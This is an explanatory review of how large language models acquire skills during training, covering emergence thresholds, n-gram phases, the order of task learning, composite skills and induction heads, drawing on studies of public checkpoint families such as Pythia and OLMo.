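# How large language models acquire, lose and shift skills during training

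## What a skill is and how its learning is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its abilities, such as forming a plural or adding two numbers, come from training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights, often billions of them) in response to text. Some abilities, such as simple copying, appear early in training, while others, such as multi-step arithmetic, appear late, if at all. Further training can strengthen an ability, change how the network carries it out, or keep it from showing in the network's answers. Researchers who study skill dynamics try to establish when and why such changes happen. They first have to decide what counts as a skill and how to determine when a model has learned it, and these choices affect their results.

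### Training, loss and checkpoints

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 3.0 if *p* is 0.05. In each training step, an optimizer calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the average loss on the current batch of text, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Studies in this literature often use the Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each.

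The loss, averaged over a large sample of text, is a single number for the whole model. It usually falls smoothly, and researchers cannot tell from it which abilities have changed. To find out, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can later load it and test the model as it was at that point, so most measurements of skill learning take place after the run is over.

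Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage and the later ones for one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. The next stages were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of desired answers, and preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the version with 32 billion weights, the stages through long-document training took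 about 47 days and the remaining stages about nine.

The short stages after pretraining can matter more for a given ability than pretraining itself. *How2Everything* (2026) tested *OLMo-2 1B*, an earlier model with a billion weights, on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The model scored 0.06 at step 20,000 and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, nearly two million steps in. It scored 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training (the fine-tuning stages). The phrase "late in training" is therefore unclear unless the stage is named.

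### Three definitions and one addition problem

A skill is, loosely, an ability that helps a model on many different examples. Researchers make this measurable in three ways. They may define a skill by a task and measure the share of correct answers. They may look for groups of examples whose loss falls at the same points in training, assuming these examples rely on the same ability. Or they may look inside the network for a mechanism, a set of components that carries out a particular computation.

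Adding two three-digit numbers can be treated as one skill and measured with one accuracy score. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) trained a small transformer (the network design behind most current language models) on such sums and followed the loss on 5,000 individual answer digits. When they grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups largely matched positions in the answer (thousands, hundreds, tens and units). The groups did not isolate carrying, since even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits needed one.

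They then split the change in each digit's loss between two checkpoints into parts, one for each direction in which the weights moved. To calculate each part, they multiplied the slope of the digit's loss in that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, then added a correction for curvature. Grouping the digits by these partial loss curves produced a cluster in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. Defining a skill by shared loss therefore gives different skills depending on whether one groups digits by total or partial loss.

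Studying mechanisms reveals a different disagreement. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes how a one-layer model adds five-digit numbers. The model's attention heads move information between positions. One head handles the sum of the two digits in a column, and the others supply information on whether the columns to the right will produce a carry. The model has to write the highest digit first, so it cannot start from the units as a schoolchild does. It can add 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column that sums to nine, but its loss is high on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two such columns.

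That failure would barely lower a test score. If every digit is equally likely, the units produce a carry with probability 0.45, and each of the other two columns sums to nine with probability 0.1. All three happen together with probability 0.0045, or in about one three-digit sum in 220. A model that got only these sums wrong would still score above 99.5%. Its accuracy would suggest that it can add, although its mechanism is a different procedure that gives the same answer as addition nearly all the time.

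Larger models trained on ordinary text may not have a single mechanism for a skill such as arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four such models by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which components changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the correct answers, and most of those neurons follow crude rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. The model answers 226 − 68 correctly because many such rules each make 158 more likely. These rules build up throughout training, so there is no definite point at which the model's arithmetic mechanism formed.

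Kangaslahti and colleagues' method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and their largest model had 40 million weights. Measuring accuracy requires only the model's answers. Largely for this reason, most comparisons across models with billions of weights measure skills as tasks, and so have the blind spot seen in the 445 + 555 case.

### Putting a date on a skill

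The emergence time of a skill is the first checkpoint at which its score passes a fixed threshold, for instance 50% accuracy. An alternative is a relative threshold, such as half of the best score that the same model ever reaches. The two sound interchangeable. Here are invented scores, in percent, for two models on one task:

| Tokens seen (billions) | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
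| Model A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 52 | 55 |
| Model B | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 95 |

With a fixed threshold of 50%, B acquires the skill at 200 billion tokens and A at 250 billion. With a threshold of half the best score, A's threshold is 27.5%, which it passes at 100 billion tokens, and B's is 47.5%, which it passes at 200 billion. A now comes first only because its lower best score gives it a lower threshold.

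Whether models appear to learn skills in the same order depends on the kind of threshold used. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, ranked 91 small tasks by emergence time in different models and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the average correlation over 36 pairs of models was 0.86. With a relative threshold of half each model's best score, the average was 0.53, and one pair's correlation was only 0.09. Their hypothesis, which is plausible, is that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being competent at the task, whereas a fixed threshold, set above chance, marks when the computation starts to work.

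Emergence times are only as precise as the checkpoint spacing. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model within the first trillion tokens, so skills that emerged between the same two checkpoints count as simultaneous.

Early in training, measurements of a skill also depend on the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's last internal state into scores for each token, because the readout itself has to learn. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", not "is". A probe, a simple classifier, was trained to tell from the internal state whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was nearly always right, while the model's own choice between the two verbs was still at chance. In small models trained from scratch, a faster-learning readout closed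 this kind of gap sooner and left the final loss almost unchanged. An early emergence time can therefore record when a model became able to express something that its internal states already held. The gap shrinks as training goes on, and the study measured it on two-way choices, so it does not show how large the gap is for longer answers.

### What a dynamical model has to supply

A list of emergence times describes when skills appear, while a dynamical model gives rules from which those times, or at least their order, should follow. It needs a state (the language model's current skills), an update rule that turns this state into the next one, and a prediction that could fail. Training itself has a state, the weights, and an update rule, the optimizer's step, but nobody can tell which abilities a model has by looking at billions of weights. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate average loss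 to model size and amount of data, don't include skills at all.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose something in between. Their state is the set of quanta acquired so far, where a quantum is a reusable computation that the model either has or lacks. Their update rule adds the missing quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, among those whose prerequisites are in place. Demand is the share of training examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity is the difficulty of learning it given what the model can already do. Suppose one quantum has a demand of 10% and a complexity of 5, and another has a demand of 4% and a complexity of 1. Their ratios are 0.02 and 0.04, so the model acquires the rarer quantum first. If learning a third quantum then reduced the more common one's complexity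 to 2, its ratio would rise to 0.05.

To test the rule, they trained a network on 64 artificial tasks of equal formal difficulty that differed in how often they appeared. Under the rule, the network should learn frequent tasks first, and it mostly did, with a correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. The rule could have failed this test because the difficulty was fixed in advance. Someone who inferred each task's complexity from when the network learned it could make the rule fit any order. Difficulty is much harder to fix in advance for ordinary text, where no list of quanta exists.

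The term "dynamic skills" also covers practical methods that adjust training to the skills a model lacks. For example, *Dynamic Skill Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Yang, 2024) describes a method that revises the fine-tuning data during training, based on which examples are hard for the model. Such a method can raise scores even if its designers are wrong about why skills appear when they do, so its success is weak evidence for any particular dynamical model of learning.

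### The public checkpoints

Many developers publish only a model's final weights, which don't show when the model learned a skill. Most evidence from larger models therefore comes from three families with public checkpoints. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has models from 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Each has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and then one every 1,000 steps. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has longer training runs with more stages. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints for *OLMo-2 1B*. LLM360 contributed Amber and Crystal, which have seven billion weights each. Amber was trained mainly on natural language, while Crystal's training data included much more code.

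These families usually include only one run for each size and recipe, with one seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. A single run can't show whether a pattern would recur with a different seed. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five Pythia sizes with nine more seeds each. The learning curves were similar across seeds, but two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss. Runs with similar accuracy also agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The largest models with extra seeds have 410 million weights, so it is still unknown how much the results for larger Pythia models depend on the seed.

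A checkpoint can also perform worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse on general tasks and mathematics than models whose training was planned to end at 20 or 40 billion. A finished run completes its learning-rate schedule, which normally ends with very small steps, while a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not reached those steps. Skills may therefore appear to emerge later when measured from checkpoints than from a series of finished models.

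Newer model families give researchers more checkpoints to study. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints of *Olmo 3*, and they name Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as other fully open models. Two more releases followed in the autumn of 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with major intermediate checkpoints and a separate one for each post-training stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning, of a model that uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for any one token. These releases make it easier to compare a skill before and after fine-tuning. Pythia is still hard to replace for studying the start of pretraining. He and colleagues found that *Olmo 3* has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, a period in which Pythia's internal states already begin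 to separate singular from plural.

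## The order in which skills appear in pretraining

Language models learn many skills in roughly the same order, even when different groups train them on different text. Their predictions first match the frequencies of single words, then those of increasingly long phrases. Models learn to copy early, to translate later, and to do multi-step arithmetic late, if at all. How consistent this order appears depends heavily on how it is measured, and its cause is still an open question.

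### Words, then phrases

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words. Someone with a large body of text and no understanding of it could predict the next word by counting *n*-grams. With *n* = 1, the prediction depends only on how common each word is, so "hand" gets the same low probability everywhere. With *n* = 2, it also depends on the previous word, and "hand" becomes more likely after "other". With *n* = 4, it depends on the previous three words, and after "on the other" the obvious guess is "hand".

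In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how closely models' predictions match counts of words and word sequences over the course of training. They collected about 78,000 words in sentences from the web, leaving out anything that occurred in the models' training data. For each word, they calculated *n*-gram probabilities, with *n* from 1 to 5, from the model's training corpus and correlated these with the model's probabilities at 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with two-word counts, and so on for longer sequences. Each correlation fell after its peak, and fell further in larger models.

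Chang and colleagues had already found the rising sequence in 2024, in five seeds of a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. Michaelov and colleagues extended it to many sizes, a second dataset and two network designs that are not transformers. They also report that word frequency, *n*-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context together explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. A high figure is partly to be expected, because any model that predicted text well would agree considerably with *n*-gram counts, which are themselves a fair guide to what comes next. The successive peaks and falls are better evidence, since general improvement at prediction wouldn't reduce agreement with the shorter counts.

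There are also signs of an early and a later stage inside the network. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked when each feature first appeared. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal state that responds to a recognizable pattern. To track them, they used a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity of many checkpoints with one common list of features. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and features for more complex patterns formed later. The researchers call the period before that point a statistical learning phase, which fits the *n*-gram results.

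### From copying to multi-step arithmetic

Liu and colleagues make the broadest comparison of when models learn to do tasks on request, rather than just predict common phrases. They propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis: skills emerge in a stable order across models, and skills that combine others emerge after their parts. They use 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple and 38 are composites that chain simple operations together. The model sees solved examples in its prompt and then a new input, and its answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

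The order they found runs approximately as follows.

| Position | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Early | Finding what a pronoun refers to | "Alice told Bob that she would be late": who is "she"? → Alice |
| Early | Changing letter case | b → B |
| Middle | Changing the form of a word | run → running |
| Later | Translation | hello → bonjour |
| Last | Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning, many composites | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 → 14 |

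For each model, Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by the first checkpoint at which the model passed 80% accuracy, then correlated the rankings between models. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlations ran from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The models came from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights.

The paper's counts are inconsistent. The text describes nine models, which make 36 pairs, and the appendix has 36. The main table has ten models and 45 pairs because it adds a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The appendix also ranks between 93 and 107 tasks for each pair, although the suite has only 91. These discrepancies don't seem to threaten the main result. With nine models and a stricter rule that required a task to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, the mean was 0.79.

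The correlation in skill order varies between pairs of models. OLMo-2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo-2 13B (0.72). The 7B and 13B models of OLMo-2 correlate with each other at 0.93, and both correlate equally well with OLMo-3 7B. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.64, is between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M, the largest and smallest models in the study. Similar size seems to matter at least as much as a common training recipe. The claim that skills appear in the same order across models therefore holds better for models of similar size than for a small model and a large one.

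### How much of the agreement is about timing?

Much of the agreement disappears when the threshold is relative to each model's own best score. At 80% of that score, the mean correlation is 0.50, and for OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-1.4B it is 0.08, indistinguishable from no correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect that weak models pass such thresholds without real competence.

A second reading is less favorable to their hypothesis: if models agree on which tasks are easy, fixed thresholds will turn that agreement into a common order, even where there is little common timing. Suppose two tasks improve in step, each reaching half its final accuracy at 100 billion tokens, but one ends at 100% and the other at 60%. A relative threshold of one half gives both the same emergence time. A fixed threshold of 50% puts the first task at 100 billion tokens and the second later, only because its final accuracy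 is lower. Both readings probably hold to some extent. The study's figures don't separate them, which would require comparing only tasks that all the models eventually master.

The spacing of checkpoints also raises the measured agreement a little. (The paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart.) With 91 tasks and about 20 possible emergence times, several tasks tie at each checkpoint on average, and two models that learned those tasks in opposite orders within one interval would still count as agreeing. Tasks that a model never learned all go into one final group, so part of the 0.81 comes from tasks that none of the models learned.

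Small test sets, by contrast, may make the measured agreement too low on some tasks. Basic arithmetic has only ten questions and one reading task has only five, so a single answer can decide whether a model passes 80%, and the resulting noise lowers correlations.

The task study's checkpoints are also much too far apart to show the *n*-gram phases. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves ran for 4,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, 2.1 billion tokens in all. That whole run would fit between two neighboring checkpoints in the task study, even at the finer of its two spacings. The two studies describe different stretches of training, so the task order can't be treated as a continuation of the *n*-gram order on the same scale.

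### Do composites come after their parts?

Liu and colleagues built the composites, so they know which operations each one contains. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires changing the word form and the case. If a model builds the composite from these two operations, both should emerge no later than the composite.

In 54 of 76 cases, or 71%, the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random, with no ties, the composite would come last a third of the time. The 71% is therefore well above chance, though well short of a rule. The total of 76 is puzzling because it is exactly twice the 38 composites that the paper lists.

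Some of the successes also provide little evidence for the hypothesis. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word ("run" to "gninnur"), and accuracy on compositions with reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training. A composite that never emerges can't emerge before its parts, so it satisfies the hypothesis automatically.

All three of the strongest violations involve finding a first letter, and they probably result from how the tasks are designed. The simple task gives the model a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and asks for the first letter, "t". The composite tasks start from a single word. One of them asks for the first letter of the Spanish translation of "hello". A model could get the answer, "h", by copying the first letter of the English word without translating it, which would make the composite task easier than the simple one.

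This problem extends beyond three tasks. Liu and colleagues note that their prerequisites describe how they designed the tasks, which may differ from how a model solves them. They cite Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found that models compute some composite functions step by step and others directly. When a model computes a function directly, there is no reason to expect it to learn the component skills first.

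### Predicting the curve of an unseen task

The same study contains a more ambitious test. Liu and colleagues tried to predict the whole learning curve of a composite task, accuracy against tokens, without using the model's scores on that task. They relied on function vectors, which are summaries of a model's internal state while it does a task. To get one, they gave the model prompts for the task, kept those it answered correctly, recorded the internal state at the last token of each, and took the average. (For OLMo-2 13B they used the output of a few attention heads instead.)

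The method then treats tasks with nearby vectors as similar. For tasks *i* and *j* with vectors *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ, the similarity is

K(*i*, *j*) = exp(−‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that σ sets. Let **k** be the list of similarities between the held-out task and all the others, and K the table of similarities among those others. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method for prediction from similar cases, gives each other task a weight:

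**w** = (K + λI)⁻¹ **k**.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The predicted accuracy at time *t* is the sum of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(*t*), where *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the accuracy on task *i* at that time. The weights are chosen from the vectors and do not depend on *t*, so the prediction is a fixed weighted sum of other tasks' learning curves.

They repeated this for 26 composites in nine models. One measure of success was R², here the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves, averaged over tasks. The other was the mean absolute error, the average gap between the two curves, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. These are the models with the best and worst values on each measure when all other tasks were available:

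| Model | R², all tasks | Error, all tasks | R², simple tasks only | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B (highest R²) | 0.838 | 0.099 | 0.860 | 0.242 |
| Crystal (lowest R²) | 0.676 | 0.133 | 0.568 | 0.315 |
| OLMo-2 7B (lowest error) | 0.767 | 0.068 | 0.693 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-410M (highest error) | 0.681 | 0.195 | 0.717 | 0.301 |

R² is a weak test here because almost any two curves that rise over training correlate well. If a skill's accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 exactly halfway through training, a straight-line prediction from 0 to 1 misses the jump but still has an R² of 0.75, about the level the study reports. R² also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low. If accuracy actually goes 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and the prediction is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, R² is 1 even though the average error is 0.45. The study also smoothed the curves beforehand, which makes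 high correlations even easier to get.

The errors are more informative. The average error for OLMo-2 7B was small, at 0.068, and only 0.017 for one task, translating French to English in capitals. When Liu and colleagues allowed only simple tasks in the blend, the error grew in every model, by 0.135 on average. For OLMo-2 13B it more than doubled, while R² rose slightly. They call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that the learning curves of composite tasks share something that the curves of their component tasks lack.

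That reading is reasonable, but the result may have a simpler explanation, because a person could pick the neighboring tasks from their names. When the held-out task is turning "CHILD" into "children", the other composites include turning "RUN" into "running" and "child" into "CHILDREN". The paper compares two versions of its own method and gives no baseline, such as the average curve of all other composites or a blend chosen by name, so it is hard to tell how much the internal vectors contribute. The method also reconstructs a curve after the fact rather than forecasting it, and because it needs correct answers to build a task's vector, it cannot be used for a skill that the model has not begun to acquire.

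### Mathematics and the school curriculum

The order in which a model learns school mathematics can be compared with the order in which schools teach it. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tests 44 skills from the Common Core, the curriculum that most US states use, from kindergarten to eighth grade. A program generates each problem in symbols and computes the answer. GPT-4 then turns the problem into words and back into symbols, and the researchers keep it only if the answer is unchanged. In a manual check of 215 problems that passed this test, 210 matched their symbolic originals.

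They ran checkpoints of Pythia-12B on these problems. At step 28,000 the model did best on a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. At step 57,000 it did best on that skill, with 37% accuracy, and on two first-grade skills. Around the middle of training it began to show a sixth-grade skill, evaluating simple expressions with exponents. This is weak evidence that the model learns skills in school order, because only seven of the 44 skills reached even 30% accuracy by the end of training, and one of the seven is from the sixth grade. Early checkpoints also often repeated the question instead of answering it, so some of the early gains came from learning to answer at all.

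The same researchers later studied Olmo, a family of models made by Ai2. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that skills tended to appear in an order that correlates with the order schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data was jumbled.

The match should be loose, because grade level is only a rough guide to what is hard for language models. The finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 91% accuracy on first-grade skills, 59% on fifth-grade skills and 38% on eighth-grade skills, but 78% on sixth-grade skills. Exponents, a sixth-grade skill, come late in school because pupils need other ideas first, but for a model "4 squared" may be a short, common string with a short answer.

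### What a shared order could come from

Models might learn things in the same order because they have similar architectures, because they train on similar data, or because some tasks are harder than others for any system that learns by small adjustments to its weights. Comparisons so far have varied some of these factors and held others fixed.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Agreement |
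|---|---|---|
| Architecture: a transformer, Mamba and RWKV (Michaelov and colleagues) | Data, data order, division into tokens | Correlation of at least 0.93 between word probabilities from step 80 on |
| Data mixture: Amber and Crystal (Liu and colleagues) | Size, developer | 0.87 between task orders |
| Size: OLMo-2 1B and 13B (Liu and colleagues) | Model family | 0.72 between task orders |

Architecture looks like the weakest explanation for the early phases. Mamba and RWKV use a running internal state instead of the transformer's attention, yet they passed through the same *n*-gram phases. However, these models had 130 to 169 million weights and their training runs were short. The task study included only transformers, so whether a different architecture would change the order in which skills appear, from copying to arithmetic, is untested.

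The order in which training examples arrive doesn't seem to matter much either. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, in random order and in three orders based on linguistic properties such as word frequency. At a billion weights, they compared random order with only one of the three. All the runs passed through the same sequence of latent phases (stages inferred from measurements of training), and the designed orders mainly changed which data the model saw during each phase. The section on steering covers whether such curricula are useful.

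The content of the data is much harder to rule out as the cause of the shared order. Crystal was trained on far more code than Amber, but both were trained on a great deal of ordinary English, as was every other model in these comparisons. The same words are common throughout that text, and so are capital letters. These shared frequencies could produce the shared order, and we can't exclude that by comparing the available model families.

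A comparison of two finished models hints that unusual training data can change the order in which skills appear. Mishra and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 had almost the same overall score, 62% and 63%. But Gemma scored 94% on multi-digit multiplication and 19% on comparing two fractions, while phi-2 scored 22% and 90%. If both had learned these skills in the same order, the model with the later skill should also have had the earlier one. So the orders must have differed unless one model lost a skill it once had. Gemma's 19% is worse than guessing among "greater", "less" and "equal" would give, so it may partly reflect how the model wrote its answers.

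Difficulty and frequency are also correlated in natural text. A two-word phrase can't be more common than either of its words, so the simplest *n*-grams are also the most frequent, and the observed phases fit either explanation. Minniti and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial tasks, and their results favored frequency, but they did not test natural text. For language models, the decisive test would compare two runs on the same text, except that in one run a hard skill is made common and an easy skill is made rare. If the order then followed the frequencies, the data would mostly determine the order, and a developer could change it.

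## Why single skills arrive suddenly while the loss falls smoothly

The average loss covers many kinds of prediction, and a single skill improves only some of them. A skill can therefore arrive within a short stretch of training and barely change the average, especially when other skills arrive at other times. Why any one skill should arrive suddenly is less obvious, since training changes the weights in small steps. The best-supported explanation is that many skills need several components that are of little use until all of them work, and that the last to form is often an attention pattern. Some reported jumps, though, come from all-or-nothing scoring.

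### How an induction head works

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it compares a vector called the query with a vector called the key at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The table of weights for a given text is the head's attention pattern.

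An induction head uses attention to continue a repetition. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, and treat each word as one token. Predicting "Dursley" takes three steps across two layers:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before it. It adds to the internal state at "Dursley" the information that "Mr" came before.
2. At the second "Mr", the induction head, in a later layer, has a query that matches positions preceded by "Mr". It therefore attends to "Dursley".
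3. The induction head copies "Dursley" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified such heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each gained from a longer context, by subtracting its average loss at the 500th token of a text from that at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed during the same period. The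 change was large enough to appear as a small bump in the average loss, which is unusual because most skills affect too few tokens.

Predictions improved for some tokens and got worse for others. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, predictions of the end of "Dursleys" improved sharply, because the name had occurred before. Predictions of "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" got worse, because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

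The evidence that induction heads caused the gain is strongest in small models. One-layer models never showed the jump, as expected of a mechanism that needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of the gain from context. For the largest models, the researchers had only a correlation in time, based on about 15 checkpoints.

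### Parts that are useless on their own

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain the suddenness with a small mathematical model. Reduced to single numbers, it has three quantities, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should equal 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − *abc*)².

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, then changes *a* at the rate

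d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*).

How fast *a* grows depends on *b* and *c*. If all three quantities are at 0.1, *a* grows at a rate of 0.01, and if all three are at 0.5, at a rate of 0.22. Progress is slow while every part is weak and speeds up as the parts improve together, so the loss stays on a plateau and then drops. If *b* and *c* are already at 1, the rate is 1 − *a*, which is highest at the start, so there is no plateau.

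To see whether real induction heads behave this way, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences with two labeled images of handwritten characters and a third image to classify. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to use the labeled examples in each sequence. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, as if the model were guessing between the two labels shown, and then rose to 99.99%.

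The researchers repeated the training with some computations fixed in working order from the start, which they call clamping. With the previous-token step clamped, the sudden phase lasted about 75,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 in normal training. With everything clamped except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Each of the three steps listed above was learned fairly smoothly when the other two already worked. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn, more labels made copying slower to learn, and both changes delayed the jump. Because the experiment changes the parts directly, it supports the explanation better than watching checkpoints could, but only for a tiny model on an artificial task.

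A sudden supply of suitable training data could also cause a sudden gain, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes this unlikely for induction heads. The study estimated which training examples contributed most to these heads and found them spread evenly over training, although their effect became visible late, when the heads' scores jumped. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them into the window of the jump.

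The set of induction heads also changes after the jump. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models with about a billion active weights each. Two-thirds of the induction heads in the finished models were detectable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But many early induction heads later lost that function while others gained it, so only about a third of all the heads in the early and final sets were in both. For example, ten early heads and six final ones, with four in common, would give both figures. A model can therefore keep a skill after many of the heads that first carried it out have stopped doing so.

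### Searching for jumps without naming the skill

Olsson and colleagues knew which skill they were looking for. POLCA, the three-stage method that Kangaslahti and colleagues used to find carrying in three-digit addition, doesn't require researchers to specify the skills in advance.

The first is to choose directions in weight space, where each weight is one coordinate. At intervals during training, the researchers computed the directions in which the loss curved most sharply and added those at right angles to the directions already chosen. Some of these directions only reflect weights swinging back and forth, so the researchers dropped any along which the average loss rose over the run.

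The second stage splits each example's change in loss among the directions. Adding up the parts over time gives every example a curve for each direction. In the third stage, a clustering program works on each direction separately, grouping examples whose curves have similar shapes. A digit can therefore fall into one group for its place in the answer and another because it needs a carry.

For addition, this procedure also revealed changes after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. Just over 35% of POLCA's clusters had their breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the clusters based on total loss. The share was 1.9% for an older method, which splits the change in loss by individual weight instead of by direction.

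The 35% figure shows that many groups' curves turned most sharply late in training, but it doesn't show how sharp those turns were. The formula that dates a breakthrough picks the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Some of the plotted curves do drop steeply, including some for the carries, while the total loss for the same digits changes more smoothly.

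The researchers also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and examined 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them (as in "Paris, the capital") from similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these two groups fell, the loss on the other tended to rise, though usually by less. Opposite movements like these are another reason the average loss can look smooth. The researchers chose the grammatical labels after reading typical examples from each group, so the match with grammar is partly a matter of judgment.

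### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on why skills arrive suddenly in models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. The tasks included finishing a repeated string, continuing a numbered list, and choosing "Mary" over "John" to complete a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. They counted a skill as present when the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

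The same skill appeared at very different points in runs that differed only in seed, and in some small models it never appeared. Larger models acquired skills earlier on average and in more of the runs. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million weights learned to repeat the string. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are usually about two billion tokens apart, or 0.7% of the run, so the jump happened within that span.

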